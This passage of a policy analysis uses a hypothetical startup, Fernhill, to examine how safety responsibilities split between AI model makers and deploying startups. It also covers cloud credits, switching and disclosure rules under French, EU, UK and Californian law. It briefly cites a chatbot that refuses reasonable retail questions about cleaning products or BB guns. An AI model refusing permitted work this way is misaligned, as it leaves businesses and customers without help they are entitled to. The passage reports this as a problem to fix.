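Given this evidence, the ability to switch is less valuable to Fernhill. If the leading models share a flaw, switching between them does not remove it, and a guardrail that checks orders against the shop's policy would help more. An AI grader from another company may also miss the same mistakes, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models used as judges favour models that resemble them.

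Switching is still valuable when a flaw affects only one model. If someone published such a flaw, Fernhill would need twelve working days to fully test and switch to a replacement, while a startup that had already tested a second model could switch the same day.

### Which safety decisions suit which company

Laufer and colleagues distinguish concerns that arise in many uses of a model, such as toxic language, from those specific to one field, such as medical malpractice. Their calculations represent safety as a single number that either company can raise, so they do not show which company should handle each kind of concern. Which company is better placed to decide depends on who understands the harm and whether it is the same in every product.

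| Harm or fault | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a chemical weapon | The model's maker | The danger is the same in every product, and few startups can judge it |
| Abusive language | The maker sets a default that the startup can tighten | Most products need similar protection, but some have younger or more vulnerable users |
| An invented refund | The startup | The maker does not know the shop's policy |
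| Refusing to discuss a legal product | The startup, within the maker's limits | The maker does not know what the shop sells |
| Wrong advice about a recalled heater | Both | The startup can supply the current recall list, and the maker can train the model to admit uncertainty |
| Revealing another customer's address | Both | The startup controls access to the database, and the maker influences how easily someone can trick the model |

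Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a retailer that buys a customer-service chatbot. The underlying model refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products, BB guns or sex toys because its maker considers the topics unacceptable. Customers become frustrated and may leave. A maker that serves thousands of different businesses cannot set one rule that suits all of them, so it should let a retailer relax this restriction.

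The case for upstream control is strongest for catastrophic harms, because a startup would bear almost none of the losses from a chemical attack but could gain a customer by removing a restriction. These economic models don't establish that case, since Tsoy excludes such harms, and accidents that customers can count and price are a poor guide to them. But a single trick that defeats the model maker's training would work in every product. A separate filter on the cloud platform would provide some protection if it did not share the model's weakness.

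Upstream companies can also change their decisions without the startup's consent. Hopkins and colleagues warn that a model update may introduce errors into a product whose developer doesn't know about the change and can't reverse it. If the model's maker decides how cautiously it talks about heaters, Fernhill needs notice of any change and time to repeat its tests.

When companies share responsibility, each may rely on the other. The maker could assume that Fernhill restricts access to addresses, while Fernhill assumes that the model will not reveal them. After a leak, each could blame the other. Fernhill can avoid most of this risk if its program gives the model only the current shopper's order. The model cannot reveal an address it never receives, and this restriction will work with any model on any cloud.

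## Rules on switching, documentation and audit

Fernhill can keep addresses away from the model on its own, but it cannot make a cloud provider export Fernhill's data in a usable format, or make a model's developer explain where the training data came from. Governments have begun to require some of this. The table lists the main rules in the order of the chain from credits to safety.

| Rule | What it affects | Position in December 2026 |
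|---|---|---|
| French digital law of May 2024 | Credits | In force, but its time limits depend on a decree that was overdue in 2025 |
| EU Data Act | Leaving a cloud | In force since September 2025; switching charges end on 12 January 2027 |
| UK commitments by AWS and Microsoft | Leaving a cloud | Voluntary, announced in March 2026 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Leaving a cloud and choosing software on it | AWS and Azure have until June 2027 to comply |
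| EU AI Act | Auditing and changing a model | In force for new models since August 2025 |
| Two Californian disclosure laws | Auditing a model | In force since January 2026 |

### France's limit on credits

The French law lets a cloud company give a business credits only for a limited time, and it bans the company from requiring exclusive use of its cloud in return. Google's offer to the startup that Jigsaw interviewed, $300,000 if it moved everything across from IBM, looks like a deal the ban would stop. Microsoft's practice of giving more credit to startups that use more Azure services would probably still be allowed, because those startups can also use other clouds.

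Parliament left the exact time limits to the government. In September 2023 a committee adopted *Amendement No CS949* (Le Hénanff, 2023), which called for a decree setting a maximum period of up to one year for each type of credit. In *Amendement No CS948*, Le Hénanff explained that credits vary too much for the law to settle the details. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the debate, the committee also deleted the word "temporary" from the article so that cloud companies could not use it to get around the limit. In the final law, the one-year maximum includes renewals.

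The government planned to issue the decree in November 2024, but an Assemblée nationale list that includes other decrees issued as late as 28 April 2025 still showed it as awaited. It is unclear whether the government has issued it since. Long delays are common in France. *Bilan de l'application des lois publiées depuis plus de six mois* (Laernoes and Lam, 2026) reviewed 17 other laws and found that governments had issued only 61 percent of the implementing measures those laws called for. Without the decree, credits in France must still expire at some point, but a cloud company could argue that the one-year limit does not yet bind it.

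These limits bind the cloud company, so a startup benefits without having to do anything. But they don't widen the startup's choice of models. Google could keep refusing to let startups spend their credits on Claude.

One objection to a time limit is that it takes free computing away from the startups it is meant to protect. The Startup Coalition raised a similar concern with the CMA. Fernhill would use its $150,000 credit over 15 months, so a one-year limit would cost it $30,000. It would also start paying three months sooner, when its product might depend on the cloud a little less. If leaving then cost $50,000 instead of $60,000, the most its cloud could overcharge it over the next 24 months before moving saved it money would fall by $10,000. Fernhill would therefore give up $30,000 to avoid a possible loss of $10,000.

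Cloud companies might respond to the limit by offering larger monthly credits, which would reduce Fernhill's loss. The calculation also ignores shoppers, who bear most of the harm if Fernhill stays with a weaker filter. Even so, the objection seems right for a startup that spends its credits slowly. It is much weaker against the ban on exclusivity, which hurts a startup only if clouds cut their offers in response. The French limit also still lets a rival cloud offer a new customer up to a year's worth of credits, which helps startups move.

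### The EU Data Act's switching duties

The Data Act protects cloud customers in the EU, including those that began on a free tier. It requires a written contract that sets out how the customer can leave (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). If Fernhill were in Dublin, it would have to give at most two months' notice. Its cloud provider would then have 30 days to complete the switch, and would have to keep the service running, give reasonable help and keep the data secure during that time. Fernhill would have at least another 30 days to retrieve anything it had forgotten.

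A cloud provider that cannot meet the 30-day limit for technical reasons must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and may take up to seven months. Fernhill can also extend the period once. Its ten-week move should fit within the normal limits if its engineers start work on the day it gives notice.

Until 12 January 2027, a cloud provider may charge for switching, but only enough to cover its direct costs. From then on, it may not charge for switching at all. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the European Commission counts egress fees for a switch among the banned charges. The ban would save Fernhill $10 out of $60,000. The startup with 500 terabytes of video could save up to $50,000, unless its provider had already waived the fee.

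Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, notes that even with the ban, a customer may have to pay for engineers' time and for both clouds during the changeover, which together make up nearly all of Fernhill's $60,000. A customer that keeps using two clouds at once may still have to pay the actual cost of moving data between them.

The Act does less to reduce the work of rebuilding, which takes most of Fernhill's ten weeks. Its strictest technical duty covers basic computing, such as virtual machines, which is already easier to move. Sellers of basic computing must take all reasonable measures to help the customer get equivalent results on the new cloud. For other services, such as the database, sellers must provide open interfaces free of charge and export the customer's data in a common machine-readable format. Fernhill's engineers would still have to rewrite the requests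 its program sends to the database.

Common technical standards could reduce that work. Once the EU publishes a standard for a type of service, providers have at least 12 months to make their services compatible with it. Until then, a startup may benefit more from the information the Act lets it get before it builds anything. Providers must tell customers, where relevant, which services are very complex or costly to leave, and must keep a public register of their data export formats. A founder could check both in an afternoon and choose a more portable database.

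Although the switch itself is free, Fernhill's cloud provider may be able to charge an early termination penalty if Fernhill leaves halfway through a $120,000 annual commitment. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* points out that the Act doesn't make clear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only insist on moving its data.

A small company can complain to its national authority, alone or with others, without going to court, and the authority must keep it informed of progress. Each country sets its own penalties. The Commission has also recommended standard contract clauses. BCLP's *EU Data Act* (2025) described a draft of them as aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. The clauses are not binding, so Fernhill could ask AWS to use them but could not require it to. They would be more useful as a checklist for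 reading AWS's own terms.

### Whether the Data Act helps with replacing a model

If Fernhill replaces Claude with GPT inside Bedrock, it stays with the same cloud provider, so the right to switch is of little use to it. If it moves from one cloud's model platform to another's, the Act may apply, although Greenberg Traurig notes that lawyers disagree about which services it covers, particularly software sold over the internet. The switching rules exempt test versions that a cloud offers for a limited time, which could include the preview of OpenAI's models on Google Cloud.

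Where the Act does apply, Fernhill should be able to take its stored prompts and answers, its few hundred example conversations and probably its guardrail settings to a new provider. It could not demand the weights of a closed model it had fine-tuned, because the Act exempts assets protected by intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The Act might reduce the $500 cost of reconnecting a replacement model, but it would hardly affect the rest of the $6,000 replacement cost.

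### Amendments that could weaken the Data Act

The European Commission has proposed changes to the Data Act as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's summary of the package lists exemptions from the switching rules for small and medium-sized providers and for providers of custom-made services. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the changes are not yet law.

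Greenberg Traurig analysed the Council text before the October agreement. In that text, both exemptions cover only contracts signed by 12 September 2025, exclude basic computing, and leave the ban on switching charges in place, so a startup signing with a hyperscaler today would lose nothing from them. The text would also expressly allow every provider to charge proportionate early termination penalties, which could matter more to a startup with a spending commitment.

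Fernhill might even gain from the exemption for small providers. It sells its assistant to shops over the internet, so under a broad reading of the Act it would also be a provider and would have to help those shops leave, with the same kind of notice periods and data exports that it expects from AWS.

### The UK's voluntary commitments

In 2025 the CMA's investigation had recommended that the authority consider designating AWS and Microsoft as companies with strategic market status, which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board decided to accept voluntary steps instead. The CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026) describes what the two companies offered UK customers:

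- They will charge no egress fees to customers who are switching, for at least 180 days. AWS had previously allowed 90 days and Microsoft 60.
- A customer can qualify by moving a single service, without leaving the cloud altogether.
- Customers who use several clouds will pay no more than cost for moving data between them.
- Both companies will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
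- Any technical standards they adopt under the EU Data Act will also apply in the UK.

AWS's new terms apply automatically to UK contracts, so a company as small as Fernhill gets them without negotiating. The longer period is more than enough for a ten-week move. The terms also allow customers to move one service at a time, so Fernhill could move its database and leave the rest of its product where it was. But the financial benefit is again only about $10.

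The CMA chose these promises while acknowledging that their effect "remains to be seen" and that customers needed further help to manage applications across clouds. Its board believed it could get the fastest results by continuing to negotiate with both companies while opening a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software. Microsoft charges rival clouds much more for some of that software than it charges its own Azure customers, and the board had seen no real progress on this. The CMA kept the option of returning to designation later.

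Critics were unhappy that the CMA had not followed the recommendation. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, quotes the non-profit The Balanced Economy, which argues that voluntary commitments tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce". Kirkwood also notes that several of the promises repeat what the Data Act already requires in the EU. Some observers question the CMA's independence because its chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon, though he took no part in this decision.

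The complaint about enforcement is weaker for egress fees than for the other promises. AWS and Microsoft agreed to write their egress fee promises into customers' contracts, so a customer billed for a transfer that should have been free could point to its contract. If a provider broke a promise to keep improving a management tool, the customer would have nothing comparable to rely on.

The board planned to review progress after six months, around the end of September. The CMA's call for evidence in November 2026 suggests that it is now looking more closely at the engineering work that makes switching expensive.

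None of the commitments requires a cloud to sell a particular model or make models easier to replace. The closest is the companies' growing support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method for connecting AI models to tools and data. If Fernhill used MCP for its order lookups, a new model could probably use the same connection.

### AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission formally designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, the Digital Markets Act's term for large platforms with special duties. They were the first cloud services to be designated, according to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The Commission found that proprietary technical features made it difficult for businesses to switch, and that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing their dependence. The finding supports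 the link between using a cloud and becoming tied to it, though it covers businesses in general rather than startups that began with credits.

*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) identifies two duties that could help. Article 6(6) bans a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between the software and services they reach through its platform. Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time access to data that users want to take elsewhere. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so these rules should be harder to ignore than the UK commitments.

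Article 6(6) might apply to models. If AWS made it unnecessarily difficult for a customer to replace an Amazon model with Claude or GPT, the customer could argue that AWS was restricting switching between services. But the article would not force Google to sell Gemini through AWS, because Google, not AWS, decides where Gemini is sold. Google Cloud is not a designated gatekeeper.

The Act's wording is also a problem for small startups, because both articles protect "end users". The Act distinguishes these from "business users", which use a platform to provide goods or services to others. Fernhill uses its cloud to serve shops and shoppers, so it looks more like a business user. A separate article gives business users access to their data, but Fernhill might not be able to rely on the ban in Article 6(6).

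Kirkwood observes that lawmakers designed few of the Act's other duties for cloud services. A third investigation, into whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market, is still open. Fernhill could benefit without bringing a case itself, because the Commission enforces the Act and any change to AWS or Azure would probably reach customers of every size.

### What the AI Act makes model makers disclose

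Rules about clouds tell Fernhill very little about how a model behaves. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act addresses this more directly. It requires a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to prepare documentation for businesses that build the model into their own products, and to keep it up to date. Businesses that only intend to build the model in are also covered, so Fernhill could ask for the documents before choosing a model.

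The documentation must include at least the items listed in Annex XII of the Act and give the business a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Makers can withhold trade secrets.

| What Fernhill might want to know | Does Annex XII require it? |
|---|---|
| Which uses the maker intends and allows | Yes |
| How to connect the model, and how long a prompt can be | Yes |
| What kind of data the maker trained it on, and where the data came from | Yes, where applicable |
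| How often it makes false promises | No |
| The results of the maker's safety tests | No |
| Advance notice of changes | No |

The maker of a model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also record its test results and its attempts to attack the model. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see this record, but it is not meant for customers. The Act therefore gives Fernhill some of the outside-the-box information that Casper and colleagues describe, but leaves out much of what an auditor would want.

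For Fernhill, the limitations are probably the most useful part. If one model's documents list trouble following long instructions, Fernhill can write more test questions about that or try another model first. It would still need all six days of safety tests before switching.

A nine-person company can use these rights without a lawyer. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed, model makers agree to answer reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The EU AI Act also lets businesses that build on a model complain to the AI Office if they believe its maker has broken the rules, but it gives them no right to inspect the model or send in an auditor.

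Makers of free and open-source models do not have to give customers this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training data. If Fernhill moved to such a model, it could gain access to the weights but lose its right to the documents.

The documentation duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the original timetable, the Commission could begin fining makers in August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council had approved amendments to the Act. The Commission had proposed the amendments mainly to delay rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and its proposal did not change Article 53.

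### When fine-tuning makes a startup responsible

Under the AI Act, a company that changes a model enough becomes the provider of a new model and takes on the duties in Article 53. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at changes that use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A company that crosses this threshold has to document only its own changes, such as the new training data.

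Fernhill is nowhere near the line. Its 300 conversations of 2,500 tokens each come to 750,000 tokens. Suppose the original maker trained the model on ten trillion tokens. Since the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens for a model of a given size, Fernhill's share is

750,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000075 percent

The startup would have to train on more than four million times as much text to reach the one-third threshold. Fear of becoming a model provider is therefore no reason for a startup to avoid fine-tuning or to keep a model that needs correcting.

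The threshold depends on how much effort goes into modifying a model, not on how dangerous the result is, and a small amount of fine-tuning might be enough to weaken a model's safety training. A startup that weakened it this way by accident would have no duty under Article 53 to tell anyone what it had changed.

Whether or not Fernhill has fine-tuned the model, it must still make sure that shoppers using the assistant know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious.

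### Disclosure under Californian law

Two Californian laws produce public information that a startup anywhere can read. SB 53, which covers the most powerful models, requires their makers to publish a report with each new model, describing its intended uses and any restrictions. The largest makers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. These reports could help Fernhill judge whether a maker takes dangerous abilities seriously, but they will not cover refunds.

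AB 2013 covers a much wider range of generative AI systems available to Californians. Their developers must post a general description of the training data, including whether it contains personal information and whether they bought or licensed any of it. A startup worried about leaked addresses could use these descriptions to decide which models to test more thoroughly.

The second law may also apply to Fernhill. It counts fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance as a substantial modification, however little computing the fine-tuning uses. If Fernhill trained its assistant on a few hundred real conversations and then offered it to Californians, it might have to disclose that those conversations contained personal information. Removing names and addresses before training would reduce the problem and leave the model with fewer of them to reveal.
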